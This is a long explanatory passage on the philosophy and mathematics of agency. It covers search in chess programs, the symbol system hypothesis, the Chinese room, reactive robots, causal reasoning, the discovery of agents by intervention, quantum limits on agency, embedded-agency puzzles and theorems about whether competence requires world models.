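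Suppose a chess program's queen can take a pawn that a rook defends. If the program looks only one move ahead, it scores the capture as a gain of 1 point and takes the pawn. If it also looks at the replies, it finds that the rook can take the queen, which makes the score 1 − 9 = −8. A quiet move that keeps the pieces level scores 0, so the program plays that instead. It doesn't need to examine the other replies to the queen's capture, because they could only lower the capture's score. With 35 legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means scoring about 1.5 million positions. Skipping replies in this way can reduce that to 2,449 if the program happens to try the best moves first.

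In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining some 200 million positions a second. Its success shows that manipulating symbols can be enough for excellent chess, but with far less selectivity than Newell and Simon expected. They thought intelligence lay in searching selectively, and wrongly considered brute force an unpromising way to play good chess. They note that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, and that a master may rely on something like 50,000 stored patterns.

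A chess program like this has no purposes outside the game. It doesn't prepare for the next match or try to stop anyone from unplugging it. If a programmer reversed the sign of the score, it would search just as thoroughly for ways to lose. But having few purposes may not disqualify it as an agent, since a spider doesn't have many either. Within a game, the program pursues checkmate by whatever route its opponent leaves open.

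### The knowledge level

*The Knowledge Level*, which Newell wrote four years after proposing the hypothesis with Simon, describes agents without mentioning symbols. On this account, an agent has knowledge, goals and a body that can act. Its behaviour follows the *principle of rationality*: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever we have to attribute to the agent for this principle to predict what it does. Programmers describe a chess program in this way when they complain that it can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know the rule about repeated positions.

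Engineers describe a single computer at several levels, including voltages, logical operations and the symbols of a program. Newell adds the *knowledge level* above the symbols. Two programs for the Tower of Hanoi might have the same knowledge of the rules and the same goal, though one uses means-ends analysis and the other tries every sequence of moves. They are alike at the knowledge level but differ at the symbol level, in how quickly they can apply their knowledge.

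In this later work, an agent is something whose behavior can be predicted from its goals and knowledge, and symbol processing is only the means of achieving this. Newell still thought that every real agent would contain a symbol system. He argued that a table representing an agent's knowledge, with an entry for what to do for each goal in each situation, would have to be infinite, so the agent must work out the entries as it needs them. Ned Block's lookup table is finite because it covers only one lifetime, so it escapes this argument in principle, but it would be too large to fit in the universe.

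The knowledge level resembles Dennett's intentional stance, as Newell acknowledges, but he claims that the level really exists in the system and isn't just a way of looking at it. He argues that a higher-level description isn't always available. Many electronic circuits, for example, perform no logical operations, so they can't be described in terms of logic. Likewise, some systems have no knowledge level. This is a fair argument against the idea that anything is an agent if we choose to see it as one, but it doesn't exclude a thermostat, whose behaviour follows easily from "it wants 20 degrees and knows that it's 18".

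Newell admits that predictions from the knowledge level often fail. He recalls a story in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other a beautiful woman he would have to marry. Even if we knew everything the princess knows and wants, we couldn't predict which door she picks. The principle of rationality also assumes that agents know everything that follows from what they know. By that standard, everyone who had learnt the usual axioms of mathematics knew Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone proved it. To explain why the proof took centuries, we have to return to the symbols and the work of searching through them.

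### Symbols without purposes

A simple logic program can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Given "if it rains, the road is wet" and "it is raining", it lists the four combinations of true and false for the two basic statements. It crosses out those that make a premise false and checks that "the road is wet" is true in the rest. With 20 basic statements, it would check 1,048,576 combinations in the same way. The program builds and transforms structured expressions, but it doesn't pursue anything. It never chooses between ways of proceeding, and it runs the same way whether or not any road is actually wet.

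A defender of the hypothesis could point to a better program. Newell, Simon and Shaw's Logic Theorist, from the 1950s, looked for proofs by selective search. For its harder proofs, it typically searched about 50 branches, while the number of possibilities a brute-force search would have had to examine runs to hundreds of digits or more. When one approach failed, it tried another, which looks rather more like pursuing a goal. But both programs process symbols, so the search for a goal is what makes the difference.

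The simple program shows that processing symbols is not enough to make something an agent. This doesn't refute Newell and Simon, who claimed only that people could make a large enough symbol system intelligent by organising it in the right way.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle attacked the sufficiency claim more directly. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing. The man looks up the shapes, follows the rules, and passes out other shapes, which turn out to be such good answers that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle's argument is roughly this:

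1. A computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to their shapes.
2. The man does the same with Chinese symbols, following the same rules.
3. He doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running a program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the slips, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he contained the whole system, and still not understand a word. Critics respond that his head might then hold a second set of beliefs that he can't put into English. They also argue that our intuitions about what a man shuffling slips could amount to may be unreliable, because if a computer needed a billion steps for one answer, the man would need about 32 years at one step per second.

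Searle's argument is about understanding, which an agent such as a spider may not need. But it also raises a question about purposes. Someone outside might ask in Chinese whether the room would like its window open, and the answer could be "yes, please" while the man inside is freezing. The answer doesn't express his wish, and it's hard to see whose wish it does express. By Newell and Simon's definition, the Chinese word for "window" doesn't stand for the window unless the word lets the system open the window or respond to it.

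One could try to fix this by putting the program in a robot with cameras and hands. Searle replied that the man would just receive more slips, some of them from a camera, without knowing what they meant. Newell and Simon think the right causal connections between symbols and objects are enough for meaning, and Searle disagrees. These connections seem to help with agency even if Searle is right about meaning, because a robot that closes the window whenever the room gets cold at least does something about the cold.

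### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, thought a robot could get far without symbols, which would suggest that symbols aren't necessary. *Intelligence without Representation* (Jordanous, 2020) describes how he wanted to build robots without explicit representations, using layers of reactive behaviour that operated independently of one another. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, so a robot can look at the world instead of storing a description of it.

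One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices in the late 1980s, although no part of it contained a plan to fetch a can. One part steered towards anything shaped like a table, and another lined the robot up with anything shaped like a can. Neither sent a message to the arm, which reached out when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. If a person put a can in its hand, Herbert carried on from there.

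Herbert shows that useful behaviour, with something very like a goal, doesn't require a central model. But the hypothesis is about *general* intelligence, and Herbert did one job. It couldn't have followed an instruction to leave the half-full cans until after lunch, which a person can follow on first hearing. Toto, a later robot from Brooks's laboratory, stored a network of landmarks so that it could return to places it had visited. The network was spread over many small behaviours, but it functioned as a map. Some theorems also suggest that competence at enough different tasks requires some kind of model.

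The hypothesis could be defended if the 0s and 1s that Herbert's processors handled count as symbols, but then *any* digital machine would count as a symbol processor. As the encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* notes, the hypothesis would then mean only that intelligence can be digital. This version is much easier to defend, but it would no longer distinguish the chess program from a digital thermostat.

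Recent mathematics by neural networks can be read as evidence for or against the necessity of symbol systems. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, together with Claude, a language model made by his employer, Anthropic. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the search while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. They produced 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified the proof a day after its release. A language model runs on billions of numerical weights learned in training, and nobody wrote a problem space or a table of operators for it. On one reading, this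 is strong evidence against the necessity of symbol systems, because the part that found the ideas isn't a symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense. On the other reading, the proof supports their hypothesis, which never required people to write the symbol structures by hand. The model wrote expressions, used them as input for its next steps, and had a checker to test the result, so it was generating and testing symbol structures on an enormous scale. Even models that don't rely on Lean still write symbols. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 '100년 난제' 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) contrasts AlphaProof, which had to prove everything in Lean, with Gemini Deep Think, a general model that solved olympiad problems faster by citing known theorems as mathematicians do. The choice between the readings depends largely on whether "the system" is the network alone or the network together with its text and its checker.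 The combination is plainly a symbol system, but researchers would have to look inside the network to find out whether it is one on its own.

### Symbols and goals in the six cases

| | Builds and transforms symbols | Searches a problem space | Predictable from goals and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Only if genes count | Generates and tests, but represents no goal | Poorly, as it has no foresight |
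| Slime mould | No | No | Roughly, when food is near |
| Lookup table | Stores them but builds none | No | As well as the person it matches |
| Driver acting from habit | Disputed | Not on a normal evening | Usually |
| Chess program that searches | Yes | Yes | Within the game |
| Thermostat | Not in any useful sense | No | Yes, but a simple rule does as well |

Genes come close to being symbols. They are physical patterns that cells copy, sometimes alter, and use to make particular proteins. But Newell and Simon also require that a symbol can stand for any expression, and a cell can't reassign its genes in that way.

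The driver is a difficult case for both accounts. *Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) accepts means-ends analysis as a general description of human thought, but argues that it needs a further notion of *strength* to explain why people vary and why they improve with practice. A strong enough habit may leave little need for search. If she drives to her old address after moving house, the principle of rationality fails to predict it, because she knows where she lives and wants to go there. Driving to the wrong house is still her action, but it can be explained only by how her brain stored the old route, whether or not it did so in symbols.

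## Is counterfactual reasoning what sets it apart?

*Counterfactual reasoning* is working out what would happen, or would have happened, under an action not taken. The map reader did this in the hedge maze when she traced a corridor to a dead end and then didn't walk down it. The driver who turned up at her old house could have avoided the mistake by asking herself at the last junction where each road would take her.

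Counterfactual reasoning is easy to confuse with adaptation, which is simpler. A system *adapts* if its behaviour would change if its actions had different effects, whether or not it does any reasoning. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing the left-hand of two levers, until an experimenter rewires them so that only the right-hand one works. After some fruitless presses, the rat happens to try the right-hand lever and stays with it. A lab assistant who had heard about the rewiring would go straight to that lever. Both adapt, but the rat need not have imagined pressing the right-hand lever before it did so.

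### Creatures that test actions in imagination

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) sorts creatures by how they test possible actions. *Darwinian creatures* have fixed behaviour, which only natural selection tests. *Skinnerian creatures*, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try actions out and repeat the ones that bring rewards. This works well unless an early mistake kills them. *Popperian creatures* test actions in their heads and throw out the worst before trying any. The philosopher Karl Popper said that this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". *Gregorian creatures*, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that others have made, above all words.

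A Popperian creature needs what Dennett calls an inner environment, which is roughly a world model. It must usually favour the same actions as the real world would, so it must contain a lot of information about the world. Dennett points out that it can't be a replica, because a little hot stove in your head would burn the little finger that touched it.

It is unclear how many animals have one. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, objects that Dennett sometimes uses too weak a standard, counting even fish as Popperian because they use information from their surroundings to filter which new actions they try. Simple association is enough for this kind of filtering. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicts food, and a nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn in a similar way. Godfrey-Smith thinks a Popperian creature must have something inside it that assesses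 the consequences of an action it hasn't performed.

He also describes *Pearlian creatures*, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which understand causes well enough to intervene. Suppose the wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. An animal that learns only by association will expect fruit the next time it feels the wind. A Skinnerian animal might learn to shake branches, but only after shaking one by chance. A Pearlian animal sees the fruit fall and realises that it could shake the branch itself.

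In 2014 Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle box that posed a similar problem. The crows repeated actions that had brought them food, but they missed shortcuts that two-year-old children found. This one experiment is weak evidence about crows, and Godfrey-Smith mentions that experiments modelled on Aesop's fable of the crow and the pitcher may show causal reasoning in birds.

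Success can be as hard to interpret as failure. In a 2005 experiment, rats drank a sweetened mixture of orange and lime, and then unsweetened lime. Afterwards they liked plain orange more than did rats whose second drink had been sweet. Godfrey-Smith presents this as classical conditioning, in a more complex form than Pavlov imagined, even though the rats seemed to have worked out that the sugar came with the orange.

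### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl distinguishes three levels of question about causes, and an aspirin can illustrate all of them.

- *Association* concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another. People who have just taken aspirin are more likely than others to have a headache, because headaches lead people to take aspirin.
- *Intervention* concerns what happens if we do something. If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?
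- *Counterfactuals* concern what would have happened otherwise. I took an aspirin and my headache went, but would it have gone anyway?

*3 layer causal hierarchy*, a note on Pearl's scheme, expresses the first kind of question as *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given that we see *x*. It expresses the second as *P*(*y* | do(*x*)), where "do" means that we bring *x* about ourselves, regardless of what would normally cause it.

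According to *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) describes a theorem that data from one level almost never settles the questions above it. For example, suppose 200 people have headaches, and a coin toss decides who takes aspirin. In each group of 100, 50 recover within the hour. Perhaps aspirin does nothing, or perhaps half of all people recover only with aspirin and the other half only without it. The second possibility would be odd, but it would produce the same trial results. A woman who took aspirin and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case, but not in the second.

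Choosing an action only requires predicting the effects of interventions. At each fork, the map reader asks where she would end up if she went left. She needs Pearl's highest level of causal reasoning only if she wonders afterwards whether the other way would have been quicker. Counterfactual reasoning, as defined at the start, covers both kinds of question. How much of this causal knowledge an observer can recover from competent behaviour is a separate question.

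### The mouse on the ice

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) informally define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues criticise the method of Orseau and colleagues for relying only on a system's actual behaviour, which could lead to the rock being classified as an agent.

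Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability *p* = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

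If it goes left, its chance is 0.30, so it should go right. Other values of *p* and *q* can reverse this.

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left (*q* = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Mouse usually slips (*p* = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both changes | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
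| Ice makes the choice irrelevant (*p* = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues pair each of these variables with a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness of the ice, *p*. The mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, *q*. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy.

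Causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent. Making the floor icier doesn't move the cheese, for instance. But an agent's policy depends on other mechanisms, and this is how the procedure finds agents:

1. Vary one variable or mechanism while holding all the others fixed except the one being watched. If that one responds, draw an arrow to it. Doing this for every pair shows, among other things, that the mouse's policy responds to both *p* and *q*.
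2. Find out which variables the mouse values for their own sake. To test position, make the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, so its policy stops responding to *p*. Position was only a means to an end. Getting the cheese has no further effects to remove, and the policy still responds to *q*.
3. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. The policy should now stop responding to *q*, because the choice can no longer affect whether the mouse gets the cheese.
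4. Label the choice a decision, because its policy passed these tests, and label getting the cheese the goal of that decision.

The mouse has to be able to find out about each change. The experimenter can allow for this by keeping the new conditions in place for many trials, and can then record the policy the mouse settles on. Changing the ice for a single trial without warning would not show whether the mouse adapts.

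Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels everything correctly under certain assumptions. The experimenter must be able to change the mechanisms freely. Agents must always choose the best policy for the new conditions and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. Real mice don't behave this reliably. Agents must also have separate goals. If a person and a robot assistant share a goal, the procedure counts them as one agent.

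### Whose adaptation is it?

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Since the thermostat doesn't adapt, it isn't an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the heater, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They take the same view of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Retraining such a program in a changed world would give it a new policy, but the finished program usually can't change its policy itself.

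In the online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the researchers replied that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. The reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. The researcher suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in their own right. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't. The researcher described these thoughts as half-developed.

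Inherited agency explains why thermostats and reflexes look purposeful, but it makes agency depend on history. A stone that a plumber carves to fit a pipe could be identical to the rock that blocked the other pipe by chance. The plumber would have carved a bigger stone for a wider pipe, so the carved stone inherits agency and the rock doesn't, although nobody could tell them apart by examining them. It seems more natural to say that the plumber is an agent and neither stone is.

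To apply the definition, we have to decide whether to count the maker as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues accept that the result depends on which variables we include. One of their examples has three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its reading is correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the reading instead, producing that kind of thermometer becomes the goal. All three descriptions are reasonable, but only because someone designed the thermometer.

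### Passing the test without reasoning

Leaving out the maker excludes the thermostat, but not a lookup table that receives the right information. Suppose a device replaces the mouse. One sensor reports whether the ice usually carries it in the direction it steers, and another reports whether the cheese is usually on the right. The device uses a four-entry table to steer right when the two answers match and left when they differ.

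A staircase light with a switch at each end can do the same job, if it is on when the switches match and off when they don't. Whenever *p* or *q* crosses one half, the sensors detect it and the device changes direction, just as the mouse would. But like the staircase light, the device doesn't work out what would happen if it went the other way.

Having a single fixed policy that takes more inputs may not set the device apart from the mouse, because the mouse may also have a fixed way of learning that determines what it does after any series of trials. A table could store what the mouse would do after each series. The experimenter could also make more drastic changes, such as putting cheese on both sides or making the mouse always slide left. If we ignore chance, the mouse's position can depend on its choice in four ways, and whether it gets the cheese can depend on its position in four ways,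 so a table with 16 entries would cover every combination.

A behavioural test therefore can't establish that a system reasons about actions it doesn't take. In a richer world, the table would soon become too large to build, so adapting to many unforeseen changes is good evidence of such reasoning. Adaptation and counterfactual reasoning are still different things, though Kenton and colleagues' definition can stand as an account of adaptation.

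A system can also reason without adapting. The chess program works out the results of thousands of moves that it never plays. If a tournament's organisers decided that stalemating an opponent would count as a win, the program would still treat stalemate as a draw and pass up easy wins. By a strict reading of the definition, it isn't an agent until someone updates its rules. Yet a programmer would only have to correct one rule, and every later search would use the correction. A table of chess moves would need a new entry for every position in which the rule made a difference.

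### Could an agent be purely quantum?

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, start from a definition that does require counterfactual reasoning. In their definition, an agent must be able to build a world model, use it to predict the probable outcome of each possible action, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. She values the exercise at 5 and getting wet at −10, and the chance of rain is 0.8. Walking is worth 5 − 10 = −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. She then does the same for the bus. Adlam and colleagues point out that she uses the same information about the world for both calculations, so in effect she needs a copy of her model for each action. We hardly notice this because ordinary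 information is easy to copy.

A *qubit*, the simplest quantum system, can be in state 0, state 1, or a combination of the two called a superposition, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. If we measure it, we find 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². No quantum process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown state, a result known as the *no-cloning theorem*.

The proof is short. Suppose a machine copies 0s and 1s perfectly. Quantum processes are *linear*, which means that their effect on a superposition follows from their effects on its parts. So the machine turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

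α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

But two true copies would be in the state

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

If 0 and 1 are equally likely, measuring two true copies gives different results half the time. Measuring the machine's two outputs always gives matching results, so they aren't true copies.

Adlam and colleagues call a system purely quantum if it undergoes neither measurement nor *decoherence*, the process by which contact with the surroundings makes quantum systems behave like ordinary objects. If its environment consists of unknown quantum states, such a system can't copy information from it to build a model. It could take a state out of the environment instead, but the model would then describe something no longer there. It also couldn't copy its model to try out different actions.

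Approximate copying doesn't help much. The standard measure of a copy's quality is its fidelity, the probability that it would pass a test for being the original. Two copies of one qubit can each have a fidelity of 5/6, but this falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows, compared with an average of 1/2 for a random guess.

Even with an unlimited supply of perfect copies, the system couldn't reliably choose the best action. In one example, the system's goal is to have a qubit in state 0, and it can either leave the qubit alone or flip it. If measuring the qubit would give 0 with probability 0.75, the system should leave it alone. The researchers' circuit tries each action on a spare copy and uses the results to control what it does to a third copy. But the results are superpositions, so the circuit performs a mixture of actions, and the probability of finding 0 drops to 0.625.

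These problems disappear if the system knows in advance that every state in its environment belongs to a particular set of distinguishable states, such as plain 0s and 1s. It can then copy those states any number of times. Adlam and colleagues regard this as the classical case and conclude that agency needs classical resources.

The conclusion depends on requiring an agent to compare alternatives. Adlam and colleagues note that a system that makes a single calculation, from one input to one action, needs no copies, so a purely quantum system could make that calculation exactly. Their argument shows that comparing alternatives has physical requirements that reacting doesn't, but it doesn't show that agents have to compare alternatives.

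They defend the requirement partly with experiments in which people feel a stronger sense of agency when they can choose between actions with different outcomes. This is evidence about what agency feels like, which may not be a good guide to what agency is. Kagan and colleagues share the intuition. They say that most people wouldn't call a thermostat a true agent, and that this is because it can't evaluate or act on alternative possibilities.

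### Five dollars or ten

A deterministic program will take only one action in a given situation. If it has a complete description of its own code and surroundings, it could in principle prove which one. To choose well, it must still evaluate what would happen if it took other actions, even though its code rules those actions out. Researchers call this a problem of *embedded agency*, because the agent is part of the world it reasons about.

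One approach is to calculate the probability of each outcome given each action. But *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that an accurate description of a deterministic world gives every untaken action a probability of zero. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, so for an untaken action it would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

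Another approach is to use proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes, a program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own code and the rules of the situation. It spends a long time looking for proofs about how much money each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 would bring more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This sounds foolproof, but the program can end up with the $5:

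1. Let *S* be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."
2. Suppose there is a proof of *S*. The program finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
3. In that case *S* is true. The first half is obviously true. The second half is true because, in standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
4. The program can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that if *S* is provable, then *S* is true.
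5. *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, says that if a system of the usual kind can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*.
6. So there is a proof of *S*. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

None of these steps contains an error. The statement that taking the $10 would bring nothing is true in the logical sense but useless as a guide to action. *Embedded Agency* calls this a *spurious counterfactual*. The program never detects the problem because it never takes the $10.

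*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) warns that an opponent could use a proof of this kind to make such a program take any action. It also describes a remedy, which is to make the program act against any proof it finds about what it will do. If it found a proof that it would take the $5, it would take the $10. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so a sound system of logic can't contain such a proof. This blocks the argument, but it doesn't explain what it means for a deterministic program to do something that its code rules out.

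Making the program unsure what it will do means the probabilities are no longer undefined, but that isn't enough either. Suppose it assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to taking the $10 and assumes that only a hardware fault would make it do so. It also expects such a fault to make it drop the money nine times out of ten. Because it treats taking the $10 as a sign of a fault, it expects to get only $1 on average by doing so, and it takes the $5 instead.

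Pearl's idea of intervention solves this version. The program should calculate what would happen if it took the $10, regardless of what would normally cause it to do so. A fault is then no more likely than usual, so the expected payoff is almost $10. The method is harder to apply to the original problem, because the program's choice follows logically from its code. *Embedded Agency* says the program would need "counterlogicals", a way to reason about what is logically impossible.

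The map reader avoids this because her map shows the hedges but not her own brain, so she can treat each turn as open while she thinks about it. The chess program avoids it similarly, because its model contains the board but not its own code. If agency required perfectly predicting the result of every action not taken, people wouldn't be agents either. An agent seems to need only a model good enough for the choice at hand, and that model can be easier to use if it leaves out most of the agent.

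### Adapting and imagining in the six cases

| | Adapts if its actions have different effects | Works out what untaken actions would lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Yes, over generations | No |
| Slime mould | Often, by growing and withdrawing | No sign of it |
| Lookup table | If its inputs reveal the change | No |
| Driver acting from habit | Once she notices the change | Not at the time, but she can |
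| Chess program that searches | Not if the rules change without its being told | Yes, within the game |
| Thermostat | No, though its designer would | No |

Adaptation alone is a poor criterion for agency. Natural selection meets this criterion, and the chess program and the thermostat get almost the same result for quite different reasons. If seeds became harder, birds with stronger beaks would have more offspring and beaks would change, but only after many birds with weak beaks had gone hungry. The slime mould likewise finds out where a corridor leads only by growing into it.

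Counterfactual reasoning separates the map reader and the chess program from the other processes. As a criterion, it also works better than deliberation for the fire commander who imagines an action before ordering it. When he rejects an action because he foresees that the roof would fall in, he has worked out the effect of something he didn't do. But the officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house without knowing why apparently did no such reasoning, and his order was just as much his own action.

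## Does competence at many tasks require an internal model and planner?

A lookup table could pass any test of behaviour without predicting the result of any action. But a table that handled many tasks for a long time would be too big to exist, so any real system that does well at many tasks may need a world model, a representation of its goals, and a planner that uses both. AI safety researchers call this organisation *agent-like structure*. If competence required it, we could infer how a system works from what it can do, and a highly competent non-agent would be impossible in practice.

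### Garrabrant's question

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, a summary page, adds that people usually take such an architecture to involve some kind of search. Garrabrant didn't think the question was well specified, because neither phrase has an agreed meaning, and he mostly expected the answer to be no. But he thought that trying to make the claim true might help to work out what both phrases should mean.

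Garrabrant replied that the lookup table may not be the counterexample it appears to be, because perhaps only a search by something with agent-like architecture could produce such a table. His longer conjecture is that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program, its causal history, or the process that brought it to someone's attention.

The last possibility is a lucky find. In the maze with ten forks, only one of the 1,024 possible lists of turns leads out. A machine that knew nothing about the maze could print all 1,024, but someone would still have to pick out the right one by trying the lists or tracing them on a map. Ned Block's table that comes into existence by cosmic accident is a harder case because nobody need have picked it out. Garrabrant suggested making the conjecture probabilistic, which would allow for such an accident.

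Including the history makes the conjecture easier to defend but less informative. The *Sphex* wasp's history includes evolution, which Garrabrant wanted his idea of architecture to cover. If the lives of ancestral wasps count as a world model and their deaths count as search, hardly any living thing could be a counterexample, and we would learn nothing about what is inside the wasp. We could also make the conjecture true by defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only agent-like architecture can produce, but then it would be a tautology.

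### Filtering out the tables

In 2021 John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, proposed looking for what he calls *selection theorems*. A selection theorem is a proof that, within a large class of systems, those that perform well by some standard must have certain features in common.

Alex Altair and colleagues sketched in 2024 how such a theorem about agents might go:

1. Take a varied class of environments and a large class of policies.
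2. Run every policy in every environment for *t* steps, and score its overall performance.
3. Discard policies that fall more than δ short of the ideal score.
4. Discard policies whose programs are longer than *n*.

They hope to prove that every policy π that survives satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*),

where struct(π) measures how agent-like the policy's structure is, from 0 to 1. Ideally, ε would shrink towards zero as the policies ran for longer and came closer to ideal performance.

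The limit on program length is meant to exclude lookup tables. Suppose each observation is a single 0 or 1. A complete table for *t* steps needs 2^(*t*+1) − 2 entries, one for each possible history. At one bit per entry, a table for 21 steps takes about 4.2 million bits, and a table for 22 steps takes about 8.4 million. If programs can be at most a megabyte (8 million bits) long, no complete table can cover more than 21 steps, while a program that works out its actions can keep acting indefinitely. The limit must also be loose enough to allow the agents.

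The environments also have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, the wall-following rule would pass every test.

Altair and colleagues posed a problem but didn't prove a theorem. They didn't define struct, the performance measure, or the class of environments, and said they didn't yet have even a conjecture. They would have found a disproof as exciting as a proof.

The length limit doesn't exclude every non-agent. A short addition program can replace a table of sums for every pair of ten-digit numbers, which would need 10²⁰ entries, but the program isn't an agent either. Even a short program with a goal may not plan. Suppose a display shows a number, and one button raises it while another lowers it. A device has to bring the number to 10, but the buttons change roles between trials. The device can press one button, remember whether the number went up, and from then on press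 whichever button moves the number towards 10. It needs a memory, and arguably a tiny world model, but it never compares possible futures. Any theorem that competence requires planning will therefore have to assume harder environments than this one.

### Every good regulator

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 *good regulator theorem* seems to offer just what Garrabrant wanted. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps something steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

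The theorem shows much less than the slogan suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator which makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model of the system, but the rule may prescribe the same response to every state. For example, if a shut valve keeps the water level in a tank constant whatever the pressure outside, the best regulator is a valve that is permanently shut. By Conant and Ashby's definition, that valve would be a model of the pressure, even though nobody could learn anything about the pressure by examining it.

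Leonard Savage's work from the 1950s has a similar limitation. He proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain rules of consistency, she acts as if maximising expected utility, given some set of beliefs. As Richens and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that she has learned anything true about the world. We might even be able to assign beliefs and preferences to a system that acts at random.

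### Reading a model off a policy

Richens and colleagues set out to prove the stronger claim that a sufficiently competent agent must have learned how its environment actually works. In their setup, the environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. The agent has at least two possible actions, sees which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other.

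The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an extra input. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, and its *depth* is the number of simple goals it contains. A goal can also include alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault".

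The agent can be imperfect. It has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

Theorem 1 of the paper is that such a policy determines a model of the environment. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate approximately how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The proof gives a method that uses either-or goals.

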